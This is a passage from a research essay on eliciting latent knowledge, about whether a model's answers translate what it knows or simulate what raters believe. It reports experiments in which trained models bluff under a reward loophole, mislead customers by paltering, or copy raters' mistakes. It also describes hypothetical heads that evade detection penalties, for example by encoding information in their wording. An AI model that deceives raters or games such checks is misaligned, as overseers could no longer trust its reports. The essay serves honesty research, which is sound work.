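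This parallel is imperfect because each model learned both ways of answering with the same weights. Two models that had learned to answer differently from the start might not have such similar internal signals. Mallen and colleagues also created the untruthful behavior deliberately by linking false labels to a name, so the experiment does not show what ordinary training on human feedback produces.

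### The false answer still needs an explanation

The defender can reply that the argument has a third premise. A direct translator may keep its knowledge separate, but when the predictor represents p as true, a faultless one would translate that signal correctly and answer that p is true.

This follows from how Friedl and colleagues define honesty. If a system assigns a 90% probability to the diamond being gone, any other answer is dishonest by definition, even if the rater would have given it.

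This reply works only if the signal represents what the model treats as true when it answers that question. An honest system can give a false answer if its view of the world is mistaken at that moment, as may have happened with the wrong answers that Yang and Jia's probes classified as correct.

When the signal does represent the model's current view, the false answer is very different evidence from separation, because a faultless translator would never give it. One clear case is therefore enough to show that the report head is not a faultless translator. A human simulator would give a false answer whenever the rater would be wrong.

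However, a translator can make mistakes. In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano notes that a model might not know how to put its internal beliefs about the tone of a French sentence into ordinary language. It could then give a wrong answer because it had not learned what the question meant, without predicting anything about the rater.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often each kind of report head would make such an error. Let r be the probability that the rater would be wrong about a question, and e the probability that an imperfect translator would answer it wrongly. The likelihood ratio for a false answer is r/e. If the rater would be wrong half the time and the translator 5% of the time, a false answer favors the human simulator by 10 to 1. If the translator would also be wrong half the time, the ratio is 1 and the answer favors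 neither.

The direct-translator reply therefore shows that a model whose knowledge is stored in a separate place need not be a human simulator, but it does not explain why the model gave a false answer. That requires evidence about what caused the error, which finding the knowledge in a separate place does not provide.

### Why a true answer does not clear a model

The converse mistake is to treat a true answer as proof that the model reports what it knows. A report head that translates the model's knowledge directly and one that simulates the rater give the same answer whenever the rater is right. A true answer to such a question therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand of them would not change the odds.

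One of Friedl and colleagues' examples shows how this could mislead a tester. An AI system answers questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A capable system that learns of the fault should ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements and usual conditions.

Suppose the system has learned to simulate an evaluator who reads the same reports but does not know that the gauge has jammed. It will answer "no wind" every day. On calm days this answer is true, even though the system does not use its knowledge that the gauge has jammed. Someone who tested it only on calm days would find no errors.

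Christiano's post on testing honesty sorts questions by how hard they are for people. People can answer some quickly, some only with careful thought, and some only with an analysis thorough enough to catch the mistakes that careful people make. A fourth group contains questions that people never get right. A system that simulated very thorough raters could answer the first three groups correctly, so a high score on those would not show that it was honest.

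A true answer is evidence for the direct translator when the rater would have been wrong. To recognize such an answer, a tester needs information the rater lacks. In the French experiment, bilingual speakers could judge the answers about tone, while the trainers used only their knowledge of grammar and definitions. Christiano points out that nobody will be able to make this check in the cases that matter most, where the AI knows something no person does.

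## What a false answer rules out and what it leaves open

When a model gives an answer that contradicts its own current view, its report head was not a faultless direct translator on that question, but it may still be one on others. For example, the same head could translate the predictor's knowledge about diamonds and do something else on questions about cameras.

If a researcher considers only the translator and the human simulator, any evidence against the translator is evidence for the human simulator. A false answer looks much less decisive once the researcher considers other report heads that would also have given it.

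### What one false answer does to the odds

Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.50 to the direct translator, 0.25 to the human simulator, and 0.25 to a *context follower*, a head that gives weight to whatever the prompt asserts. The researcher then asks the model a question on which it has an accurate signal, and it answers falsely.

Suppose the translator slips on 2% of such questions. The human simulator answers falsely whenever the rater would be wrong, say on 30% of them, and the context follower does so whenever the prompt contains a misleading claim, say on another 30%. All these inputs are illustrative, and no experiment has measured them. Multiplying each prior by the chance of a false answer, then dividing by the total of 0.16, gives the posteriors:

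| Report head | Prior | Chance of a false answer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.06 |
| Human simulator | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.47 |
| Context follower | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.47 |

The false answer raises the probability of the human simulator from 25% to 47%, and it is strong evidence for the simulator over the translator, at 15 to 1. But it raises the probability of the context follower by the same amount, so the odds between the simulator and the context follower are still even.

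Collecting more false answers of the same kind cannot raise the probability of the human simulator above one half. If each answer is independent once the type of head is fixed, a second false answer lowers the probability of the translator to about 0.4% and leaves the other two types at 49.8% each.

The figure of 0.02 also assumes that a translator hardly ever makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher reserves 0.10 of the translator's 0.50 probability for one that has learned part of its mapping wrong and gets 30% of the questions wrong. After one false answer, the reliable translator has a probability of about 4%, the faulty one 16%, and the other two heads 40% each. The chance that the head is some kind of direct translator is now one in five instead of one in sixteen.

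### Other heads that would give the same answer

If a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera, a human simulator answers correctly that the diamond is gone. Several other kinds of report head could still answer "safe".

A *translator with a faulty mapping* reads the predictor's knowledge but converts it wrongly into human terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that determines whether a diamond is in the room by checking if the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. This works only while those variables keep the meaning the translator relies on, and many small changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. A human simulator would still work after most of these changes, because it needs only the predictor's variables for the video and the actions.

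The right mapping may also be hard to find. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that forecasts long-run events from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Answering a question about one person's beliefs would then require a long translation that could go wrong at many points. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They note that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be when a question has no counterpart in the system's model.

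A *pleasing head* gives whichever answer will earn the best rating. In Friedl and colleagues' formal model, the evaluator scores an answer 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise, so the answer the evaluator believes always gets the highest score. Under that rule, a pleasing head and a human simulator would give the same answers. Their answers differ when raters reward something besides agreement with their beliefs. For example, an owner who suspects that the diamond is gone, but gives higher ratings to reassuring reports, would train a pleasing head to answer "safe". A human simulator would report the owner's suspicion.

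A *fixed-answer head* gives the same answer to a whole class of questions because that answer earned the most reward overall in training. If "safe" always earned a modest reward, and "gone" earned a larger one only with proof, a head could learn to answer "safe" every time without representing anybody's beliefs or wishes.

A *character head* answers as some character would. If asked to play a guard who slept through the robbery, it answers that the diamond is safe. This head simulates the character's belief, not the rater's, and the rater may know that the guard is mistaken.

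A context follower would answer "safe" if the prompt contained a memo saying so, which fits Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's explanation of sycophancy. A rater with the same memo could compare it with the footage and reject it.

A head may also combine these policies. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, developers reward report heads for answering with little computation. A head could then answer "safe" as soon as it can determine that the diamond will still be there, the owner will think it is, or both. Suppose a robber rigs the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Before the predictor has worked out whether the robber steals the diamond, it is already clear that the owner won't believe in a theft, so the head answers "safe". Unlike a human simulator, this head answers correctly when the diamond is there but the owner thinks it is gone.

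In its review of contest proposals, the Alignment Research Center describes a stranger combination, in which a head uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits what the human sees, then answers as if that world were real. If the evidence would leave a person 70% sure that the diamond was safe, the head would answer "safe" in about 70% of such cases. Its answers change when the predictor's state changes, but they give the person no new information about the diamond.

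Each of these heads could answer "safe" in the vault with the rigged camera, as the human simulator does. In a few experiments, researchers created the false answers themselves or changed the training that produced them, so the cause is much better known than it would be in a model trained for ordinary use.

### A customer with nothing to go on

After training on customer satisfaction, the shopping assistant in Liang and colleagues' *Machine Bullshit* made many more unfounded claims that a product had the feature a customer wanted. These claims were false answers from a model that had the facts only when the assistant had information that the feature was absent, because when it had no information about the feature, it had no knowledge to hold back.

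In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the "human" feedback used to train the assistant came from another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played a customer. The customer consulted the assistant about three products, decided which to buy, if any, and picked the better of two such conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. In the version that produced the false claims, the customer gave its feedback before learning whether the product had the feature.

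A customer who saw only the prices had no reason to believe the claim before hearing it. A customer shopping for 8K resolution might even guess that the cheapest of three televisions lacks it. Training the assistant to simulate what the customer believed beforehand should have made "unknown" a more common answer. Instead, when the assistant had no information, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

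The customer does come to believe the claim once the assistant makes it, but a defender of the human simulator can't use that belief to explain why the assistant chose its answer, because the belief results from the answer. A trusting customer will believe whichever answer the assistant gives. A head that reported the customer's final belief could therefore say "yes" or "no", and something else, such as a better rating, would have to make it choose "yes". Christiano and colleagues' human simulator doesn't leave the answer open in this way, because its own answer is not part of the evidence it starts from.

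*RLHS* explains where the better rating comes from. A customer who gives feedback at the end of the conversation has to estimate how good the purchase will be, and the assistant has already influenced that estimate. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for raising expectations, whether or not the product can meet them. In the experiments with Llama 2 7B, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell below zero, on a scale where buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the required feature scored −1.

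Another sign of pleasing is that the trained assistant misled customers without stating anything false. The share of its responses that contained *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, rose by 57.8 percentage points. An investment adviser palters by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering works by changing the listener's beliefs, so a report head that stated what the customer already believed would not need it. A researcher who looked only for answers that contradict an internal signal would miss paltering.

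Liang and colleagues also trained a version of the assistant on feedback that simulated customers gave after seeing what they had bought. This assistant admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. One would expect this of a pleasing head, because an honest answer now got a better rating. But the customers now also knew the facts, so a head that simulated their beliefs would have become honest too. The result shows that the timing of the feedback matters, but it does not distinguish pleasing from belief simulation.

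Even the assistant that learned from immediate feedback still used some of what it knew in its answers. It claimed that the feature was present in 97.8% of cases when that was true, compared with 67.9% when it was false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the information the assistant had and the claim it made fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Its reporting head may partly translate what the model knows and partly say what pleases the rater, or it may have learned a strong habit of saying yes that it overrides when the facts are bad enough.

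### A false answer with no rater

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, produced false answers without any human judgment in the reward. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning, and a computer program checked the answers. Their main task was a set of puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle gives some facts and some rules for deriving more facts, then asks whether a particular goal follows. The model can answer DERIVABLE and give a proof, or UNDERIVABLE and list everything that does follow. The program can check either the proof or the list.

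Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left a loophole by giving a reward of b for the answer DERIVABLE even without a valid proof. The answer UNDERIVABLE received a reward of r if the accompanying list was correct and nothing if it contained an error. When the goal doesn't follow, a model can therefore falsely answer DERIVABLE and receive b for certain, or answer honestly and receive r with probability p, where p is its success rate at writing correct lists. The honest answer has a higher average reward only if pr is greater than b.

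The training algorithm turns this comparison into a push on the model. It samples a group of answers to the same puzzle and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If k of the n answers are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts, the expected advantage of each kind over the average is:

bluff: ((n − k)/n) · (b − pr)

honest attempt: (k/n) · (pr − b)

When b is greater than pr, every group that contains both kinds of answer pushes the model toward bluffing. The model for the easier puzzles started with a success rate of 0.77, so if the guaranteed reward were 0.6, r would have to be more than about 0.78 for honesty to earn more than bluffing. Early in training, puzzles whose goal does follow also push the model toward DERIVABLE, because that is the right answer to them.

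The outcomes mostly followed this arithmetic. At the start, the model answered UNDERIVABLE on 99% of the puzzles where that was correct. When pr/b was 0.80, honesty collapsed, and that share fell to at most 3% by the end. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 recovered, because practice raised the success rate before the honest attempts disappeared.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate as at the start of training, so improving no longer brought extra reward. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with the real checker survived.

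Bottman and Oblomkov tested what ten collapsed models still represented, using a linear probe that they had fitted to the starting model's activations before the reinforcement learning and did not refit afterward. Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle at random, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, so all ten had retained information about the truth.

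But the probe's scores for the underivable puzzles had risen. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, which is also what the models now answered. In the runs where the models ended up answering honestly, the same cutoff still classified 91% to 99.6% of all the puzzles correctly.

These figures complicate the claim that the collapsed models knew the right answers. With the old cutoff, the probe correctly identifies at most 45% of the underivable puzzles, and only 2% in one model. The models' internal representation of these puzzles may have shifted partway toward the false answer. Or the probe may have picked up the answer the model was about to give along with the truth, because it reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. In either case, the models' activations still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle, but this difference hardly affected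 their answers.

The models could not have been copying an evaluator's mistaken belief here. Friedl and colleagues' "evaluation simulator" reports the evaluator's best guess about the question, but the checking program never classified an underivable goal as derivable. It could not distinguish a bluff from a failed proof of a derivable goal, and it gave both the same reward.

The same kind of reward can produce errors that look much more like a human simulator's. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models to judge short Python programs. Answering CORRECT earned b without any check, while answering BUGGY earned r only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. With pr/b at 0.80, the share of buggy programs that one model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 30 training steps. An engineer who had overlooked the bugs would also have called these programs correct, so an observer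 could easily conclude that the model had learned to imitate such an engineer.

Changing the reward reversed the errors. With pr/b at 3, the model after 100 training steps called 93% of buggy programs buggy but only 45% of correct programs correct, down from 80% before training. A careless engineer's opinion of a program would not depend on the model's reward. Each of these results comes from a single run. The figures on collapsed models' activations come from the logic puzzles, so nobody has shown that the code models kept an equally clear signal.

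### Answering for a character

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models playing ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five generic characters from various past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether", and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

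In one method, Sturgeon and colleagues created the characters by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers per character, written by another model playing the part. The fine-tuned model identified itself as the character in 98.4% of its answers to questions about its name, birthplace and so on. To test whether the model's internal representation of what is true had also changed, they used a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05.

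The model also gave up these beliefs easily. Sturgeon and colleagues presented one of the character's false claims as the model's own answer, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. It stood by the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims that the character would have accepted. It often took the claim back while still speaking as the character, so the low figure doesn't mean that the role-play had broken down.

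The false answers in this experiment follow the character's beliefs, not the rater's. A present-day reader who asks "Darwin" about light expects to hear about the aether but doesn't believe in it, and may well rate the answer highly. The experiment therefore separates the rating, the rater's belief and the character's belief, which are easy to confuse in ordinary question answering.

The models also seem to represent a character's beliefs separately from the truth. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would believe from those the character would reject. The probe's direction in the activations was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. A model that can represent what Darwin would think could presumably represent what a rater would think, but that alone would not show that its report head uses the rater's view when nobody has asked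 it to answer as a character.

Other training methods changed more than the model's words. *Open character training* fine-tunes a model on a written description of a character's outlook, then on the character's reflections about itself. This raised the false beliefs by 0.124 on the probe's scale, and the model defended them 62.3% of the time. The largest shift came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many unrelated topics. In such a model, false statements denying or excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale. Across all the topics tested, the model maintained 56% of the false claims and used them in its reasoning 82% of the time when a later question depended on them.

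A false answer from one of these models is therefore weaker evidence about its report head, because its internal view may have moved in the same direction as its answers. The probe measures such shifts only roughly. After ordinary fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, against 0.86 for the true statements they accepted. These false beliefs were not clearly in the false region to begin with, perhaps because the probe responds partly to how plausible a statement sounds. In emergently misaligned models, the probe scores for some kinds of false claim hardly changed, even though the model asserted and defended them.

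### A simulator built by hand

The "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues made in 2023 are the closest thing to a human simulator that researchers have built on purpose. The team trained eight base models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 models. In prompts that mention Bob, the models learned to make errors that follow simple rules. Bob thinks that the largest city in a region is its capital, that a review containing any of 2,000 positive words is favorable, and that a sentence containing a word like "not" contradicts the one before.

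The training labels for these prompts were wrong in a regular, learnable way. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions becomes an evaluation simulator. The quirky models show that a model can learn to copy mistakes while keeping the correct answer in its activations. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on easy questions in prompts with Alice, the truthful character, and tested them on hard questions in Bob's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance.

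Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while some in later layers followed the model's false output instead. This is consistent with the model working out the facts first and then forming Bob's answer. However, the models had trouble learning to imitate Bob's mistakes about capitals and about who wrote which books.

The models still differ from a human simulator. Some prompts ask what Bob thinks, as in "Does Bob think that" a certain city is in the Northern hemisphere. If Bob does think so, "yes" is a true answer even when the city is in the Southern hemisphere. These cases show that a model can answer for Bob when asked to, which is closer to role-play than to stating a rater's mistaken belief as fact.

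Bob's rules also involve no inference from limited evidence. A human simulator would work out what the rater can see and what the rater would conclude from it. In the hemisphere task, Bob answers "yes" if a city's longitude is greater than zero, which means it lies east of Greenwich. He is right about Berlin and wrong about Sydney and Chicago. To reproduce his answers, a model has to know where the cities are and then use the wrong coordinate. Someone who saw only Bob's prompts could describe the model as simulating a person who confuses longitude with latitude, or as a direct translator with a faulty mapping. Both descriptions would predict the same answer for every city.

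## Training history and head structure as evidence

Report heads that give the same answers can differ in how they learned to answer and how they compute their answers. A researcher who cannot tell two heads apart by their answers might therefore examine their training labels or their structure. A finding is evidence for a human simulator only if a simulator would be more likely to show it than a direct translator or any other head that gives the rater's answer.

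### Predictable mistakes in the labels

If the raters ever make a mistake, Christiano and colleagues note, training will prefer the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

In a hypothetical case, the setting sun casts a reflection on the pedestal that raters mistake for the diamond. In 1,000 of a million training questions, a thief has stolen the diamond at sunset and the raters have written "safe". The predictor's variables represent the diamond as being in the thief's bag. Training penalizes a direct translator for answering "gone" on all 1,000 questions, but not a human simulator, which answers "safe" as the raters did.

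The simulator gains only from mistakes that follow a pattern. Friedl and colleagues distinguish systematic mistakes from noisy ones, which nobody could predict. If a rater mislabels one question in a hundred at random, the most likely label for any question is still the true answer, so the simulator has no advantage.

They call a rater's mistakes *learnable* if, for some training question, the system's best guess about the rater's verdict would differ from its best guess about the truth. When there are two possible answers and the system is sure of the truth, mistakes are learnable only if raters are wrong more than half the time in some recognizable kind of case. If the reflection fools them in only 30% of sunset thefts, "gone" is still the most likely label, and the honest answer earns the most reward.

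That threshold depends on scoring each answer only as right or wrong. Language models often learn from a penalty called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If 70% of the labels for sunset thefts are "gone" and 30% are "safe", a translator that gives "gone" a probability of 99% has an average penalty of 1.39. A simulator that gives it 70%, matching the raters, averages 0.61. Cross-entropy therefore favors the simulator when raters make a pattern of mistakes, even if they are usually right.

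### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues state their theorems using *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which arrows show what affects what. The diagrams include the system's decisions, the reward it receives in training, and facts about the environment. An arrow into a decision means that the system has the information at the start of the arrow when it decides.

In their example of a system that judges computer code, Y stands for whether the code is correct, E for the engineer's verdict, D for the system's answer and U for the reward. Arrows run from D and E to U because the reward depends on whether the answer matches the verdict. No arrow runs from Y to U because developers cannot base a reward on something they do not observe. The truth can affect the reward only through the engineer, so it has no effect when the bugs are too subtle for the engineer to see.

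A shift in circumstances, such as a move to code with subtler bugs, changes the probabilities of some of these variables. Friedl and colleagues treat an AI system as a rule that specifies a way of answering for every such shift.

An answer can be honest and still false, since honesty depends only on what the system considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with two football referees who each honestly make a false call. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare errors about an offside. The other wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call.

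If an infallible video review rewards correct calls, each referee does best by giving his own best guess, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. But if the reviewer is fallible and always judges a certain kind of close play to be offside, a referee who has noticed this will get more reward by calling those plays offside, whatever he saw.

### From mistaken labels to a simulator

The theorem on learnable mistakes generalizes the referee's situation. Let x be everything the system observes, and let "argmax" pick out the value of y with the highest probability. The proof then runs:

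1. The system earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's verdict, and 0 otherwise.
2. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes, so for some training question, argmax P(E = y | x) differs from argmax P(Y = y | x).
3. A system that earns the highest possible reward gives the likeliest verdict.
4. A capable enough system has an accurate model of its environment, by an earlier theorem of two of the co-authors, Richens and Everitt. It therefore considers the other answer more probable.
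5. The system's answer is not what it believes, so it is dishonest. It is an "evaluation simulator".

This argument reaches the same conclusion as the argument from separation, which starts from a probe that found an accurate signal. This one instead derives separation from the premises that the raters made learnable mistakes and that the system performs optimally. The system has an accurate model of the world and answers as the raters would, so its answers contradict what it knows wherever the raters are predictably wrong.

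A defender could test the premise about mistakes without examining the model's internals, by relabeling a sample of the training questions using better information and checking whether the mistakes in the original labels follow a pattern. The premise about optimal performance is much harder to establish.

### What "robustly capable" requires

The theorem applies to "robustly capable" systems, a term that Friedl and colleagues define in two ways. In the main text, it means a system that answers optimally under every possible change of circumstances. Since the reward is for matching the evaluator, such a system must give the evaluator's most likely verdict everywhere, including in situations that never came up in training. It would therefore reproduce the evaluator's predictable errors in those situations even if every training label were correct. Under this definition, the conclusion follows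 from the assumption of optimal performance, whether or not the training labels contain mistakes.

The formal version of the theorem requires optimal answers only in training situations. The mistakes now matter because the system has to reproduce them in those situations. But the premises don't determine how it answers in other situations.

A *patched translator* is a head that translates the predictor's knowledge faithfully, except that it always answers "safe" when the sun is low. It fits every label in the sunset example, including the 1,000 wrong ones. It is dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, which requires only one dishonest answer, but it is not a human simulator. If a thief rigs the camera at noon, the patched translator answers "gone", while a human simulator answers "safe".

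Which of these heads training would find may depend more on how varied the raters' mistakes are than on how many there are. A single exception takes little space to store, but if the raters go wrong in thousands of different ways, the list of exceptions becomes long, and reproducing the reasoning behind all the mistakes may be simpler. The strongest evidence from training history would therefore be a head that makes a typical human mistake of a kind absent from its training labels. A list of exceptions could not produce that mistake, though a pleasing head might also make it.

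Real systems also fall short of the optimum. Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models, for instance, had trouble learning some of the systematic errors in their labels. In the sunset example, a perfectly honest translator matches 99.9% of the labels, so a training run that stops at 99.9% could have produced it. More capable systems should come closer to the optimum. Christiano and colleagues read the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting mislabeled cases to be a problem mainly for very powerful systems, because the best possible predictor of the labels will always take the labeler into account.

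The theorem also assumes that the system's answer affects only its reward. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained did not meet this assumption, because its answers changed what the customer believed before the customer gave a rating.

### When every label is correct

Correct labels remove the simulator's advantage over the translator, leaving the two equally rewarded. Friedl and colleagues prove this by comparing a reward for true answers with a reward for answers that match the evaluator's. If the evaluator is always right in training, the same ways of answering are optimal under both rewards, so a system could have learned to pursue either truth or agreement with the evaluator.

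Their result applies to training methods that are "indifferent" between the two kinds of system, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method may output either one. Learning that a model was trained on perfect labels removes one reason to suspect a simulator, without giving any reason to think that the model is honest.

### How many mistakes training can tolerate

A few mistakes need not decide the outcome if something else in training favors the translator. Developers can add a penalty to the loss for some feature of the head, such as its size. Let ε be the share of questions with learnable mistakes, c the average cost to the translator of each one, and R the penalty for the feature, with R_S for the simulator and R_T for the translator. If λ sets the weight of the penalty, training prefers the translator when:

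ε · c < λ · (R_S − R_T)

Christiano and colleagues use the term "margin of error" for the amount of error that training can tolerate in this way. If a head could learn direct translation from 10,000 examples, developers could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. If learning it took a billion examples, they might need an error rate of one in a billion.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the effect of mistaken or arbitrary human judgments on training. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that arbitrary differences in wording or judgment aren't penalized. A second AI could point out how raters might be wrong, so that they withhold labels when in doubt. Developers could also search for the few training examples that most influence how the head answers confusing questions, then recheck or discard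 them.

None of this helps unless R_S is larger than R_T. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a feature that a human simulator must have but a direct translator does not need. They wanted to penalize this feature in training, but it would also be evidence about a finished model. It could be more reliable as evidence than as a penalty, because training against a penalty favors heads that evade it.

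### The size and speed of the head

A direct translator might be a smaller head than a human simulator, because it only has to map the predictor's variables to human concepts, while the simulator has to contain the rater's whole way of reasoning about the world.

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor represents individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that behave in characteristic ways, such as moving diagonally at a constant speed. A simulator has to store how each object behaves, which takes a fairly short description however many cells the object contains. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so it is the larger head if the objects are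 large enough.

Speed fails as a criterion for a similar reason. Looking up an answer may take longer than simulating a person's reasoning, because the translator has 10 trillion variables to search. The simulator's work depends on how hard the questions are for people, and the training questions may be easy. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because neither head could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message contains. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a well-designed set of questions could give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

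Some contestants hoped to avoid the problem of size by starting with a simple predictor. The Alignment Research Center's review of their proposals describes training a series of gradually more complex predictors, each with its own report head. The translator might be the simplest head for the first predictor, and updating it for each later predictor might always be easier than replacing it with a simulator. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that learns honesty early will stay honest, because each later step requires only a small adjustment.

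The counterexample is a predictor that learns a new way to represent the world. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking individual cells and later begin to track whole moving objects as well, at first giving this method little weight. The old translator does not work on the new representation, and adding a complete second translator may be harder than adding a human simulator. The head could then translate knowledge stored in the old form and simulate the rater for knowledge stored in the new one. In that case, even an accurate record of the head's early honesty would mislead a researcher about the finished model.

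### Where the head branches off

The predictor works out what happens in the vault before it forecasts the video. A direct translator can read the diamond's location at that earlier stage, while a human simulator seems to need the finished forecast. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a head for the total computation behind the activations it reads. They would also penalize the head's own computation, since the head could otherwise redo the predictor's work from the raw inputs.

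The idea works well when a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen with a picture of it, and the screen rips an hour later in view of the camera. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't until the predictor has computed the rip, because only then is it clear that the owner will find out.

This order is reversed when the robber rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has worked out the rigging, it can determine what the owner will believe, but it still has to work out whether the robber will steal the diamond.

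A head could output "safe" and stop as soon as it detects either that the diamond will be there or that the owner will think so. In ordinary training cases the owner is right, so this head gives the same answers as the translator, sometimes sooner. In the rigged vault, it branches off early, as a translator should, but still gives the false answer "safe".

Contestants proposed related tests, such as counting how many of the predictor's activations a head reads. If the head can choose which activations to read for each question, the same robbery is a counterexample, because the head may need only a few activations to work out what the owner will believe but many more to work out the truth. Forcing the head to read a small fixed set may also fail. According to the Alignment Research Center, a predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language and store each one wherever there is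 room, so no fixed set of activations would always contain the diamond's location.

Early branching shows that a head does not depend on the finished forecast, but it doesn't show whether the head uses information about the theft itself or only facts that determine what the owner will see.

### Whether the head works with a different predictor

Unlike a human simulator, a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed penalizing a head by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

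They give a reason for this besides catching simulators. Someone who knows the rater's model of the world and has the translator's dictionary already knows a lot about the predictor, so describing the predictor and translator together might take little more space than describing the predictor alone. That would cancel out the translator's disadvantage in size.

The counterexample is a head that memorizes its predictor. Before each answer, it picks a part of the predictor at random and compares it with a stored description. If they match, the head simulates the rater; otherwise, it outputs nonsense. This head works with exactly one predictor, so it does as well on the penalty as any translator could, and the check takes very little time.

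The stored description could be long, but a large predictor may have a short description. For example, a predictor that models the world atom by atom applies the same few laws to every atom. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor must also represent how the world starts out, including everything it knows about human psychology, and this cannot be short. They doubt that this rescues the proposal but leave the question open.

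For a finished model, the test provides stronger evidence when the head keeps working than when it breaks down. A head that still gives sensible answers after someone scrambles everything except the actions and the video cannot have been reading the diamond's location. A head that breaks down may be a translator, but it may also be checking its predictor, or the scrambling may have damaged computation that any head would need.

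### Whether the answers vary with the predictor's state

Two vaults can produce identical footage even if a thief has robbed only one. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, while a direct translator gives different answers. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding heads whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is the random-seed head, which uses the predictor's state to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage.

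Suppose the footage would leave a person 70% sure that the diamond is safe. If a robbed vault and an unrobbed vault both have this footage, the translator always gives different answers for the two and the simulator never does. If the random choices for the two vaults are independent, the random-seed head gives different answers in 42% of such pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). But in half of these, both answers are wrong, so a difference between its answers does not show which vault the thief robbed.

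A stricter proposal was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would not help much. But the head could pass information to the second AI in code, by varying the wording of its answers or by choosing what to say on questions that people cannot check. Contestants restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent, but a head asked about the far side of the moon, for example, could still say almost anything without contradicting its other answers.

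Another proposal concerned how smoothly the answers change. In a hypothetical series of robberies, the thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera, each time twice as fast as before. In the tenth robbery the screen goes up between two frames, so the footage no longer shows it being raised. The translator answers "gone" every time, while the simulator answers "gone" nine times and then switches to "safe", although the events in the vault are almost the same as in the ninth robbery.

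This test requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one, the distance between the predictor's activations, could be a poor one. If the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change the list but could describe a very different world, so even a perfect translator's answers would change sharply.

### Odd patterns across many answers

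Comparing answers to many questions can reveal signs of simulation that no single answer reveals. Christiano and colleagues describe a vault in which the diamond looks safe either because the system stopped the robber or because someone tampered with the camera. Some action sequences include a step that looks innocent but helps corrupt the camera, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly. The predictor correctly estimates a 49% chance of tampering after this step. People notice the step but think the chance of tampering is 1%, the same as the chance that the system stops the robber.

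After this step, the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. A human simulator assigns equal probability to tampering and a successful defense, so each gets about 25% on average. It gives both together only 0.5%, because either one is enough to explain the footage, whereas independence would predict about 6%. The translator gives tampering 49%, a successful defense 1% and both together 0.5%, as independence predicts. A strong negative correlation between the two answers would therefore suggest that the head is inferring causes from footage.

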